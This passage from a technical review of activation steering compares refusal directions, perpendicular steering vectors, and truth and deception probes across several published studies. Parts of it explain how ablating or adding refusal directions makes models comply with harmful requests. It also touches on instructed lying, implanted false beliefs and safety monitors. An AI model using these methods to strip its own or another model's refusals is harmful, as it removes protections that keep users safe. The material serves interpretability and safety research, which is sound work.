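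The size of the random component is unclear. Venkatesh and Kurapath say they chose it to keep the vector's total length about the same. But adding a perpendicular component of length b to a vector of length 1 gives a total length of √(1 + b²), so b must be small unless they also rescaled the result. The cosine with the original vector would be 0.98 if b were 0.2, and 0.71 if they mixed equal amounts of the two and rescaled. In either case, the perturbed vector keeps much of the original, so similar effects would not be surprising.

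In a more telling control, steering with the random component alone gave 96 to 102 percent of the score obtained with the steering vector. If a random vector does as well as a politeness vector, the politeness vector most likely doesn't measurably change politeness. The scores came from lists of marker words and stylistic features such as sentence length. The formality scores also seem to have been close to their maximum of 1, because the paper describes a difference of 0.022 as less than 2.5 percent. That left little room for steering to increase them.

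In the later version, a random perturbation of the same length as the steering vector also changed the token scores, by about as much as steering did, but the text measures did not detect the change. These experiments are therefore poor evidence for the null-space explanation, although a weaker form, in which some components matter much less than others, is plausible.

### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors that write code

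A 2024 experiment found over 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that made Qwen1.5 1.8B Chat respond to requests with computer code. It started with one such vector, found by an unsupervised search and added at layer 8. The experiment then used gradient descent to search for a new vector that would produce the same average activations at layer 16 but was perpendicular to every vector found so far. It repeated this step until the new vectors' length shrank to zero, after 1,558 of them.

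When the model was asked for bomb-making instructions, the early vectors made it write Python classes with names like "Bomb", and a few later ones made it write JavaScript. The vectors became less reliable as the count neared 900. After about the 1,030th, most of them made the model either comply in ordinary prose or refuse. This assessment was informal and relied mainly on reading the outputs, but the next-token probabilities under roughly the first 700 vectors also stayed close to those under the original vector.

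In an online discussion of the result, one reader suggested that each vector contains a small component of a single "write code" direction. The geometry limits how large these components can be. Let u be that direction, with length 1, and let v₁, …, vₙ be n perpendicular vectors. We can use the vᵢ, scaled to length 1, as axes and add more axes until they span the space. The cosine between u and vᵢ is then u's coordinate along that axis. The squares of all of u's coordinates sum to 1, so

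cos²(u, v₁) + … + cos²(u, vₙ) ≤ 1.

If 800 vectors are perpendicular to each other, their average squared cosine with any single direction is at most 1/800, so their average cosine with it is at most about 0.035. No more than 11 of them can have a cosine of 0.3 or higher with that direction.

Small cosines would explain why the vectors had to be so long. The original vector had length 7, while the perpendicular ones had lengths of about 20. At length 20, a cosine of 0.035 gives a push of 0.7 along u. Scaling the vectors down to length 7 would reduce the push to 0.25, and those tested at that length no longer produced code.

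Averages of the vectors also produced code once they were rescaled to the original length. Before rescaling, the average of the first 20 led to a refusal, which seemed to contradict this explanation, because if every vector has a component along u, their average should have one too. Another reader pointed out that averaging n perpendicular vectors of equal length divides the length by √n. The average of 20 vectors of length 20 therefore has a length of only 4.5, and even individual vectors failed at length 7. Rescaling worked less cleanly for three other behaviors, such as writing science problems.

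But a single direction can't be the whole explanation. In this model's 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.022 with any given direction, so 0.035 is only 1.6 times the chance level. About one random vector in 18 has a cosine at least that large with the right sign, so if a push of 0.7 along u were enough, random vectors of length 20 should quite often make the model write code.

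A follow-up experiment compared the layer 16 activations that different steering vectors produced on a harmless question about feeding a cat. The coding vectors produced very similar activations, while random vectors produced dissimilar ones. The search may have found several effective directions, or it may have relied on the nonlinearity of the layers between the steered layer and layer 16, which can map perpendicular inputs to nearly parallel outputs.

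These vectors came from a search designed to find them, so they don't show that ordinary methods produce perpendicular vectors with the same effect. But ordinary steering vectors can also be redundant. Cheng and colleagues set random coordinates of their refusal vectors to zero and used what remained to make models comply with harmful requests. In Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing 52 percent of the coordinates of the difference-of-means vector lowered the attack success rate only from 85 to 80 percent. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing 53 percent lowered it from 80 to 52 percent.

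If we split a vector's coordinates at random into two halves, the two new vectors are perpendicular, and each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the original. Their squared cosines add up to 1, the most that the bound allows. The Llama result suggests that either half would remove most refusals on its own. So we could find two perpendicular vectors with nearly the same effect without a special search, as long as each contains enough of the direction that matters.

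### Different vectors acting through one circuit

The similar activations at layer 16 suggest that later layers can make the effects of different steering directions converge. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for vectors that improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Steering at different layers shifted the final activation in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75. The exception was steering at the last layer, which had a cosine of around 0.21 with the others. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, the vector from a very early layer was not similar to any of the others, but it still changed behavior on a different set of questions.

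Cheng and colleagues traced the route in detail for refusal, using the connection scores mentioned earlier. For a connection from the output of component a, such as an attention head, to the input of a later component b, the score is

score(a → b) = Δa · g.

Here Δa is the change that steering causes in a's output. The vector g measures how sensitive the model's choice between two tokens is to b's input, averaged over ten strengths from near zero to full. The two tokens are the ones the model would write next with and without steering. If steering changes a's output by (2, −1) and g is (0.3, 0.1), the connection scores 0.5.

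This gives a score for one token, but a refusal spans a whole reply. Cheng and colleagues therefore feed the steered reply back to the model and compute the scores at every position where the steered and unsteered models would choose different tokens. They average the scores over positions and replies, and repeat the process with the unsteered reply. The data include harmful requests that steering makes the model answer and harmless requests that steering makes it refuse.

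To test a circuit built from the highest-scoring connections, they steer the model but hold every other connection at its unsteered value. If the difference between the two tokens' scores is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with the circuit alone, the circuit recovers 8.5 of the 10 points, or 85 percent. Recovering 85 percent took 900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma 2 2B, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama 3.2 3B and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen3 8B. The connections outside the circuit recovered almost nothing by themselves.

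In Gemma and Llama, the difference of means and the two optimized vectors, one of which was trained on preferences between replies, had low cosine similarity to one another. Yet their circuits shared about 90 percent or more of their connections, measured as a fraction of the smaller circuit. Two random circuits that each contained a tenth of all connections would share about 10 percent. The high overlap helps explain why each vector could also act through the circuits found for the others.

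Steering mainly changed the information that attention heads passed on, rather than which tokens they attended to. Fixing the attention weights at their unsteered values reduced the effect of the difference-of-means direction by about 9 percent on average, while fixing the information passed on reduced it by 64 percent.

Some heads had similar outputs for all three vectors, including one in layer 16 of Gemma whose output was associated with words such as "forbidden". But a head in layer 25 produced words about harm for the difference of means and the preference-trained vector, and not for the other optimized vector. The vectors can therefore share most of a circuit even though the information passing through it partly differs.

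Cheng and colleagues also looked for coordinates that matter to all three vectors. They divided each coordinate's estimated contribution to the steering effect by its value in the vector, and deleted the coordinates with the lowest ratios. Most of the effect remained after they deleted about 85 percent of coordinates in Gemma, 96 percent in Llama and 88 percent in Qwen. The sets of remaining coordinates overlapped far more than chance would predict.

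Each coordinate's contribution is its value in the vector multiplied by the model's average sensitivity to that coordinate. The shared coordinates therefore show that the model is sensitive to similar coordinates under all three vectors, but not that the vectors themselves have large values there.

The three vectors weren't independent. Training the optimized vectors required examples of the model complying with harmful requests, and Cheng and colleagues generated these by steering with the difference-of-means vector. Gradient descent was therefore partly training the new vectors to reproduce that vector's outputs, at the same layer. The optimized vectors still had notably low cosine similarity with it, but one trained on replies from another source might use a different circuit.

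Some of the overlap may also come from the way the circuits are defined. Any vector that makes the model write "I cannot" has to act through components that raise the scores of those words. In Gemma, 34 of the 100 highest-scoring connections for the difference-of-means vector lead directly to the output layer. A circuit for another behavior, such as replying in French, would be a better control than a random circuit because it would show how much of the shared circuit is specific to refusal.

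We also can't tell from swapping circuits whether later layers turn different changes into the same effect or the vectors share a small component that causes it. The cosines between the vectors, 0.10 to 0.42, are consistent with both explanations. One could test this by removing from each vector its components along the others and steering with the remainder. If the remainders still produced refusals through the same circuit, the first explanation would have to be right.

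The experiments tested only refusal, at one layer per model, and didn't include probe directions or dictionary features. We therefore can't tell from them whether a probe for honesty and an SAE feature for honesty would share a circuit.

### Vectors for different traits that change the same behavior

The same kind of convergence can make steering less specific. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to control five traits of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as a tool-using agent. To make each steering vector, Yap trained a ridge-regularized probe for the trait on SAE feature activations, then summed the features' decoder directions, weighted by the probe's coefficients.

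The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a highest cosine of 0.086. Yap tested each of them at a coefficient of 2 on 50 tasks in which the model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user a question. The table gives the changes from the unsteered model, in standard deviations:

| Vector | Layer | Its own trait | Autonomy | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22 | +0.94 | +0.94 | +1.00 |
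| Tool use | 21 | +0.62 | +0.68 | +0.62 |
| Persistence | 23 | −0.52 | +1.29 | +0.25 |
| Risk-taking | 21 | +0.40 | +1.29 | +0.26 |
| Deference | 15 | −0.52 | +0.52 | +0.75 |

Every vector increased autonomy, and none affected its own trait more than all the others. The persistence and deference vectors moved their own traits the wrong way. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly act on a single tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user.

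Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user a question and as deferential if it does, so the two scores always move in opposite directions. A run in which the model uses no tools also counts as autonomous, and the model used none in 38 percent of unsteered runs. The persistence and risk-taking vectors both reached 1.29, the value that would result if 27 of the 50 unsteered runs and all of the steered runs contained no question. These vectors may only have stopped the model from asking questions. Tool use, which Yap counted separately, rose much less with these two vectors than with the other three.

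The low cosines are also hard to interpret because most of the vectors act at different layers. Only the tool-use and risk-taking vectors share a layer, and their cosine is −0.065. Both made the model ask the user fewer questions, so they would seem interchangeable by that measure alone, but they differed in what the model did instead. At a coefficient of 3, the tool-use vector tripled the number of tool calls, and 88 percent of them were web searches. The risk-taking vector did not increase calls to other tools even in its best condition, and the model called no tool at all in 70 percent of runs.

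## Refusal

Refusal directions look more interchangeable when researchers count a single outcome than when they also examine what the model does. So do Yap's vectors for tool use and risk-taking.

### The claim that one direction controls refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction mediates refusal. Their evidence was that removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. Consistent with this claim, an unreadable string of text that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing harmful requests also lowered the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the direction to about the level of harmless requests.

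These tests show that one direction can control refusals of harmful requests. They don't rule out other directions that can do the same, or show that this direction controls refusals made for other reasons. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as closer to an existence proof, and say that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

In their own tests, removing the direction worked less well on Llama 2 7B when the model had its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. It gave harmful replies to only 23 percent of test requests with that prompt, compared with 80 percent without a system prompt. Further tests suggested that the prompt's content didn't fully explain the difference. Still, a model instructed to refuse may do so partly through another mechanism.

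### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues tested whether refusals made for other reasons share the direction. Six of their eleven categories concern safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests the model can't fulfill: tasks it has no means of doing, questions that treat it as a person, incomplete requests, and questions with no definite answer. The eleventh, labeled over-refusal, contrasts unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound unsafe. For each category, they computed a difference of means from 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 benign ones.

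In Gemma 2 9B, the eleven directions typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, but they fall into two clear groups. The published cosines average 0.71 among the seven directions for safety and over-refusal, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups. The cosine is 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and crime, and −0.06 between those for over-refusal and incomplete requests. Sampling noise can't explain such gaps, because when Joad and colleagues drew many small samples from one large pool, the resulting directions had an average cosine of at least 0.92 with the direction for the whole pool.

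The middling cosines are weaker evidence of a shared refusal component than they seem, because ten of the eleven directions subtract the average activation for the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose a and b are the average activations for two kinds of refusal and c is the benign average, all measured from a common center, and that the three vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The dot product of a − c and b − c is then |c|², and each difference has a squared length of 2|c|², so their cosine is 0.5 even though a and b have a cosine of 0. Over-refusal, the one category with its own benign prompts, has cosines of −0.06 to 0.24 with the four non-safety directions. The shared pool can't be the only influence, though, because one safety direction that uses it has similarly low cosines with those four.

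The steering test used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refuses half of each group. It therefore responds correctly to half of all the prompts, as would a model that refuses everything. At the main strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of both harmful and benign prompts, so accuracy stayed near 50 percent and the results barely distinguished the directions. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which produced refusal rates of 65 and 70 percent in Llama 3 8B and had almost no effect in Qwen 7B.

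Results at lower strengths are more informative. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of benign prompts refused:

| Direction | Gemma, α = 10 | Gemma, α = 30 | Gemma, α = 60 | Gemma, α = 100 | Llama, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 31 |
| Professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 58 / 31 |
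| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 | 55 / 31 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 | 46 / 30 |

At a strength of 30, the advice direction made Gemma refuse 82 percent of benign prompts, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 38 percent. With either direction, it refused more than 90 percent of harmful prompts. In Llama, the directions differed in their effect on harmful prompts. Without steering, Llama refused 44 percent of harmful prompts and 26 percent of benign ones. The crime direction raised refusals of harmful prompts by 16 points and the direction for incomplete requests raised them by 2, while both increased over-refusal by nearly the same amount.

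Joad and colleagues describe refusal steering as a single control knob, with the same trade-off whichever direction they add. That description fits the results at the strongest settings, but the Llama results suggest that some directions are more selective at moderate strength. However, the Llama sweep probably used different prompts from the main test, since its refusal rates don't start at 50 percent.

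### How the direction changes the refusal

The directions also differ in the reasons the model gives for refusing. Joad and colleagues took 25 harmful requests that each model refuses without steering, steered along each direction, and had a language model classify the replies. When steered along the directions for unsupported tasks and for treating the model as a person, Gemma cited its own limitations in every reply. Along the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76 percent of replies. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it couldn't understand the question.

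The pattern was weaker in the other models. When steered with the direction for treating the model as a person, both Llama and Qwen still cited safety most often.

The reason given for refusing could depend on the topics of the prompts rather than the kind of refusal. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then rebuilt the directions. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's capabilities raised the number of refusals citing capability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the other five rewrites moved the count by only 4 to 7 replies, and two didn't move it in the intended direction. The kind of refusal therefore matters in at least one case, but these results don't establish that it generally matters more than topic.

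### Directions built from dictionary features

Directions that average ten SAE features also raised refusal and over-refusal together. In Gemma, at the highest strength, they produced refusal rates of 71 to 100 percent on harmful prompts and 65 to 100 percent on benign ones. Random sets of features had much weaker effects.

Dictionary directions match differences of means less closely in Llama. The dictionary direction for crime made the model refuse 98 percent of benign prompts but only 59 percent of harmful ones, while the corresponding difference of means made it refuse 100 percent of both. A mismatched dictionary may have contributed to this difference, because the paper lists Llama 3 8B as the steered model but used an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

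Joad and colleagues also report cosines of 0.85 to 0.97 between dictionary features and the differences of means. For each prompt, they summed the decoder directions of the top refusal features, weighted by each feature's activity, and compared the sum with the difference of means. A high cosine shows that a weighted combination of features can reproduce the direction, but not that any single feature, or the unweighted average used for steering, points the same way.

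The reconstructions for over-refusal and for treating the model as a person each have a cosine of about 0.97 with their own difference of means, which is an angle of about 14 degrees. The two differences of means are 76 degrees apart, so the reconstructions must typically be at least 48 degrees apart. Even if both reconstructions use the same features, they must weight them very differently.

Joad and colleagues argue that the features are largely the same, because nearly 900 of the 1,000 top-ranked features appear on the list for every category. But an SAE activates only a few features at a time, and the comparison used a single token position. Many of the 1,000 may have been almost inactive on all the prompts, and the lists would then overlap for that reason alone. The overlap of the ten features used for steering would be a better test.

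### Why adding and removing a direction can disagree

When Joad and colleagues removed directions instead of adding them, the categories no longer looked interchangeable. In Gemma, no single-category direction eliminated more than 14 percent of refusals in a test pool covering all eleven categories. In Llama, the directions eliminated 14 to 39 percent. In Qwen, most eliminated less than 15 percent, but the one labeled over-refusal eliminated more than 70 percent.

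This disagreement doesn't by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose that refusal depends only on the activation's component along one direction u, and that this component has size a. Let v̂ have length 1 and a cosine of c with u. Adding αv̂ raises the component along u by αc, so a direction with c = 0.5 works as well as u itself at twice the strength. If the activation has no other component along v̂, ablating v̂ reduces the component along u from a to

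a(1 − c²).

Ablation leaves 75 percent of the component when c = 0.5 and still leaves 19 percent when c = 0.9, with no adjustable strength to compensate. Addition can therefore work with a rough approximation to the right direction, while ablation needs an accurate one. Even if refusal depended on only one direction, directions with cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 could behave alike when added but fail to transfer when ablated.

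The examples used to build a direction also affect its results more than the category labels suggest. One direction built from a safety dataset eliminated 2 percent of Gemma's refusals, while another built from the same dataset eliminated 76 percent. Because directions from one dataset can differ this much, a direction's failure to transfer between two categories is poor evidence that refusals in those categories depend on separate mechanisms.

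Joad and colleagues take the success of a mixed-source direction, built from prompts in all eleven categories, as evidence of a shared core. They report that it eliminated 87 percent of refusals in Qwen, 70 percent in Llama and 81 percent in Gemma, but in their detailed results the Qwen figure belongs to a direction built from one dataset, and the Llama and Gemma figures are the best of five draws from a more selective mixture. The plain mixture averaged 35 to 46 percent. Mixed examples can produce a direction that transfers broadly, but mixing alone doesn't ensure it.

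Removing a single direction and comparing its effect across categories gives better evidence that refusal has more than one component. In Gemma, removing the most effective direction eliminated 97 percent of refusals in the safety group but only 41 percent for requests the model can't fulfill. If both groups shared one direction and the estimate of it was inaccurate, removal should have been less effective in both. The gap was narrower in Qwen, at 92 and 76 percent, so the separation between the two groups may vary by model.

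Ablation also differs from subtraction in its effect on harmless prompts. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSMIC* that these prompts usually have some component along the refusal direction too. If the component averages 10 on harmful requests and 4 on harmless ones, subtracting the difference of means lowers the harmful average to 4, the normal level for a harmless request. Ablation sets the component to 0 for both, which may not be a normal level for either kind of request. A change in behavior after ablation could therefore come partly from this unusual level.

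### A probe, a feature and an optimized direction compared

Joad and colleagues mainly compare kinds of refusal, whereas *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares methods on one kind, declining to answer a factual question instead of making up an answer. Kazei gave 784 questions to Qwen3 1.7B, which answered 30 percent correctly and 51 percent incorrectly and refused the other 19 percent. Kazei then used a probe, a dictionary feature and direct optimization to look for directions that would turn the wrong answers into refusals.

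The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart (cosines of 0.64 to 0.16). Yet adding a vector along any of them, no longer than the activation itself, made the model begin most of its wrong answers with the opening of a refusal, usually one starting with "As". By that measure, the three methods have the same effect.

However, only about a third of these replies became refusals, and the rest returned to answering the question. Forcing the model to start with the same opening, without steering, produced the same proportion of refusals. Kazei intervened only once, just before the reply, so the vectors may have done little more than determine its first word. Directions that only raise the scores of the same few words can differ in almost every other respect. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a vector longer than the activation produced complete refusals 87 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent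 for shorter vectors.

Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, but originally correct answers stayed correct. The directions therefore seem to affect whether the model attempts an answer, not the information it has learned.

The probe direction was also 63 degrees from the difference of means for the same examples, a cosine of about 0.45. The difference of means lay almost entirely along the two axes on which the activations varied most, but the probe direction did not. We would expect this from a classifier that discounts noisy directions.

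Refusals for lack of knowledge may also differ from refusals on safety grounds. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two in six models, using 213 matched sets of four prompts. At every layer, activations for the two kinds of refused prompt were less similar than those for the matched control prompts. If refusing put the model into one common state, we would expect activations for the refused prompts to be more similar than those for the controls.

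### Cones of refusal directions

Several directions can control even ordinary safety refusals. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to find directions that cause refusals when added and suppress them when removed, with little effect on replies to harmless requests. They then extended the search from single directions to cones. An N-dimensional cone consists of all nonzero vectors

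λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the bᵢ are perpendicular and have length 1. The search aims to make every direction in the cone control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest samples became much less effective, especially in smaller models.

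A cone can be consistent with the single-direction claim. Suppose again that only u matters, and choose N mutually perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of 1/√N with u. Every direction in their cone then has a cosine of at least 1/√N with u, which is about 0.45 for N = 5. Adding any of these directions strongly enough would cause refusals.

Removing these directions is a harder test, because removing one that has a cosine of 0.45 with u leaves 80 percent of the component along u. If a single direction controls refusal, ablation should therefore work worst at the edges of the cone and get worse there as N increases. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablation tended to fail first at the edges. Their cones show that many directions work, but the number of dimensions in a cone is not the number of mechanisms.

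Perpendicular directions can also interact. If u and v are perpendicular, ablating v at one layer leaves the component along u unchanged at that layer. But later layers take the altered activation as input and may add less along u. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized a direction perpendicular to the difference of means and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore define a stricter condition. Let h_l be the activation at layer l, and let h_l[−v] be the activation there after ablating v at every layer up to and including l. Two directions u and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, for every layer l in the set,

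cos(h_l, u) = cos(h_l[−v], u)

and

cos(h_l, v) = cos(h_l[−u], v).

In other words, removing either direction from the activations leaves their cosine similarity with the other unchanged. The search penalizes violations but doesn't rule them out, so the equalities hold only approximately. The penalty applies only to the last token of harmful requests.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference of means and of one another. Each suppressed refusals far more than a random vector did, though each additional direction had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together had a larger effect than removing one, but combining differences of means from several layers did not increase the effect. These directions are stronger evidence for multiple mechanisms than the cones are, because directions that controlled refusal only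 through a shared component would be unlikely to pass the test for independence.

Representational independence is still not conclusive evidence of distinct mechanisms. It concerns how strongly each direction appears in the activations, so two independent directions could act through the same later components, as Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors largely do. Wollschläger and colleagues also used difference-of-means steering to generate the training replies for every direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

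### How many dimensions refusal needs

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ask how many dimensions are enough to control refusal. They call a behavior t-dimensionally steerable if both addition and ablation keep improving up to t dimensions and then level off. A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent and shows the intended change.

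The experiments covered spaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For safety refusals, the contrast was between harmful and harmless requests, and one dimension was enough for control. All three ways of extracting the direction worked in Qwen, and two of them worked in Llama. For general refusals, the contrast was between replies that refuse a harmless request and replies that answer it, and even five dimensions didn't give reliable control. Ablation remained ineffective in Llama and damaged the coherence of the text in Qwen.

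Removing the safety directions also did little to stop the models from refusing harmless requests when instructed to refuse everything. Like Arditi and colleagues' system prompt result, this suggests that refusing on instruction doesn't depend much on the usual refusal direction.

It is less clear that general refusal needs more than five dimensions. Wang and colleagues recorded the safety activations at the end of the request but the general ones at the end of the reply. The general directions may therefore represent text that already contains a refusal, not the decision to refuse. Their methods also summarize differences between activations without searching for directions that change behavior, so another set of five directions, or even a single direction, might be enough.

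The number of refusal dimensions may also depend on training, and so vary between models. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make removing a single direction less effective.

Low cosines alone can't establish how many directions control refusal either. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026) controlled refusal while moving activations in directions far from the difference of means. They do not conclude from this that one direction is insufficient. Their model has 3,584 dimensions, in which two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so we should expect directions to be nearly perpendicular by default. As a better test, they suggest restricting the intervention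 to the refusal direction and measuring how much control is lost.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

The usual contrast is between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, so the resulting direction may capture the model's recognition of harm, its decision to refuse, or both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues used steering to test the difference. Adding a harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless requests as harmful. Adding a refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing that judgment. The researchers measured the judgment by asking the model whether the request was harmful and allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. Adding the harmfulness direction pushes the answer toward "Certainly" because the model judges the request harmful, while adding the refusal direction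 pushes it toward "No" because the model is more inclined to refuse. They also found cases in which a model seems to judge a request harmless but refuses it anyway.

However, reading the harm and refusal directions at different token positions, as Zhao and colleagues did, doesn't fully separate them. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measures both directions at those positions on requests that a model answered or refused. On the refusal direction, answered requests scored 2.5 to 3.1 standard deviations above the benign average, and refused requests scored 6.3 to 8.3 above it. The harm scores followed the same pattern. A model may refuse because it detects more harm, so the two scores can rise together even if they measure different things.

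Joad and colleagues sorted their prompts by both harmfulness and the model's response, which allows another comparison. In Gemma, just before the reply, the usual contrast had an average cosine of only about 0.10 with a contrast between refused and answered benign prompts, and 0.47 with a contrast between refused and answered harmful prompts. These last two contrasts both hold harmfulness fixed and vary only refusal, but their cosine with each other was just 0.28. If one direction represented the decision to refuse, whatever the reason, they should have been much closer.

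The choice of prompts might explain the gap. Benign prompts that a model refuses often sound dangerous, and harmful prompts that it answers may be milder than those it refuses, so neither contrast completely isolates the decision to refuse. On a separate dataset, the cosine was 0.39 instead of 0.10. Noise doesn't explain the gap, since repeated estimates of even the least stable contrast had an average cosine of 0.77.

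*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also finds that the over-refusal direction differs from the harmful-refusal direction. Activations for over-refused prompts needed substantially more principal components to account for 80 percent of their variance. That may partly reflect more varied prompts, and it doesn't show how many directions controlling over-refusal would require.

Which of the two a method picks up depends largely on its training examples and objective:

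- A difference of means between harmful and harmless requests includes everything that differs on average between them, so it can contain both harm and refusal.
- A probe trained on the same labels can use whichever signal separates the groups with less noise, and high accuracy doesn't show which one it used. Kazei's probe avoids this problem because it compares refusals with wrong answers, and neither group consists of harmful requests.
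- Dictionary features chosen by the usual contrast have the same ambiguity as the difference of means. GPT-4 labeled several of Joad and colleagues' shared refusal features as detecting harmful or impossible requests, but it saw only the prompts on which they were most active. It had no replies from which to recognize a feature for refusing.
- An optimized direction aims at the reply itself. Gradient descent can produce refusals by making a request seem harmful, by triggering the refusal directly, or by doing some of each.

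Zhao and colleagues' question about harmfulness could be used with any steering direction to test whether it makes the model classify a request as harmful or only makes it refuse. Joad and colleagues, Kazei, and Wollschläger and colleagues scored mainly the replies, so their results show that different methods can produce refusals, but not whether those methods also make the model classify the request as harmful.

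## Honesty and truthfulness

Contrasts for refusal can mix recognizing harm with deciding to refuse, and contrasts for honesty can mix even more properties. A direction labeled "truth" or "honesty" may track whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, or whether the model is saying what it believes.

### Truth, belief and honesty

"Belief" here means that a model's activations represent a statement as true, whatever the model outputs. Beliefs can be wrong, so honesty doesn't guarantee truth. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a referee who relays a linesman's mistaken offside call and is honest but wrong because he lacked the facts. Another referee distrusts a correct call because he wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes. He too can be honest and wrong, although he had all the information he needed.

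The same separation can occur when a model names the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| Situation | Answer | True? | Believed? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Canberra | yes | yes | yes |
| Instruction to lie | Sydney | no | no | no |
| Earlier training on false information | Sydney | no | yes | yes |
| False training plus an instruction to lie | Canberra | yes | no | no |
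| Playing an ill-informed character | Sydney | no | no | no intent to deceive |

The contrast determines which of these properties a difference of means captures. With plain true and false statements about which the model's beliefs are accurate, truth and belief change together, and honesty isn't involved because nobody is asserting anything. Comparing ordinary answers with answers given under an instruction to lie also varies honesty, but it varies the instruction too. Comparing lies with the same false sentences in role-play holds truth and belief fixed and mainly varies the intent to deceive.

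Directions from different contrasts can have a high cosine similarity but different targets. Suppose belief, the likelihood of the text, honesty and the instruction each contribute a component of equal length, and these components are perpendicular to each other. True and false statements differ only in belief and likelihood, while an instruction to lie changes all four. The cosine between the true/false direction and the lying direction is then 2/(√2 · √4), or 0.71, but half of the lying direction's squared length comes from honesty and the instruction.

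Training a model to assert falsehoods is one way to separate its beliefs from its statements. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used two kinds of training data for each false claim: one contained instructions to assert the claim and never admit that it was false, and the other described a world in which the claim was true. A truth probe then scored the original fact and the implanted claim. The more the original fact still outscored the claim, the more misaligned the model's answers were on two other sets of questions (correlations across facts of 0.96 and 0.77). This suggests that the probe measures something closer to the model's belief than to its stated answer. But *Believe It or Not* (2025) points out that a probe might recognize implanted facts by traces of the synthetic text used to teach them, so its main test also implants true facts.

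*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to separate claims that people of a past era believed from claims that even they would have considered false. This probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. The paper also cautions that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. *Position* (2026) raises a similar objection to deception probes, testing them on sarcasm, on characters who don't know that what they say is false, and on models translating someone else's lie. The text in these cases resembles deception, but the model isn't deceiving anyone.

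Many honesty directions come from instructions, partly because instructed replies are easy to label. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) could label instructed replies by their system prompts but needed a language model to judge spontaneous replies, few of which contained fabrications. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also separates instructed lies from hallucinations, the false answers a model gives when it is supposed to answer correctly.

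Herbster and colleagues gave the model the same facts in their honest and dishonest prompts. Both versions described a supposed failure by the model, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The resulting direction therefore can't simply reflect whether the model knew about the failure, though it may partly reflect the instruction.

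### Early evidence from attention heads

The comparison between probes and differences of means for truthfulness goes back to *Inference-Time Intervention*, in which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered LLaMA 7B through its attention heads. They trained a probe on each head's output, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and selected the heads with the most accurate probes. They then shifted each selected head's output at every generated token by α standard deviations of its activations along the chosen direction.

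They tuned α separately for each kind of direction. The score multiplies the rates of truthful and informative answers, so that a model can't do well by always declining to comment. The last column measures how much steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text:

| Direction | Best α | Truthful and informative | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
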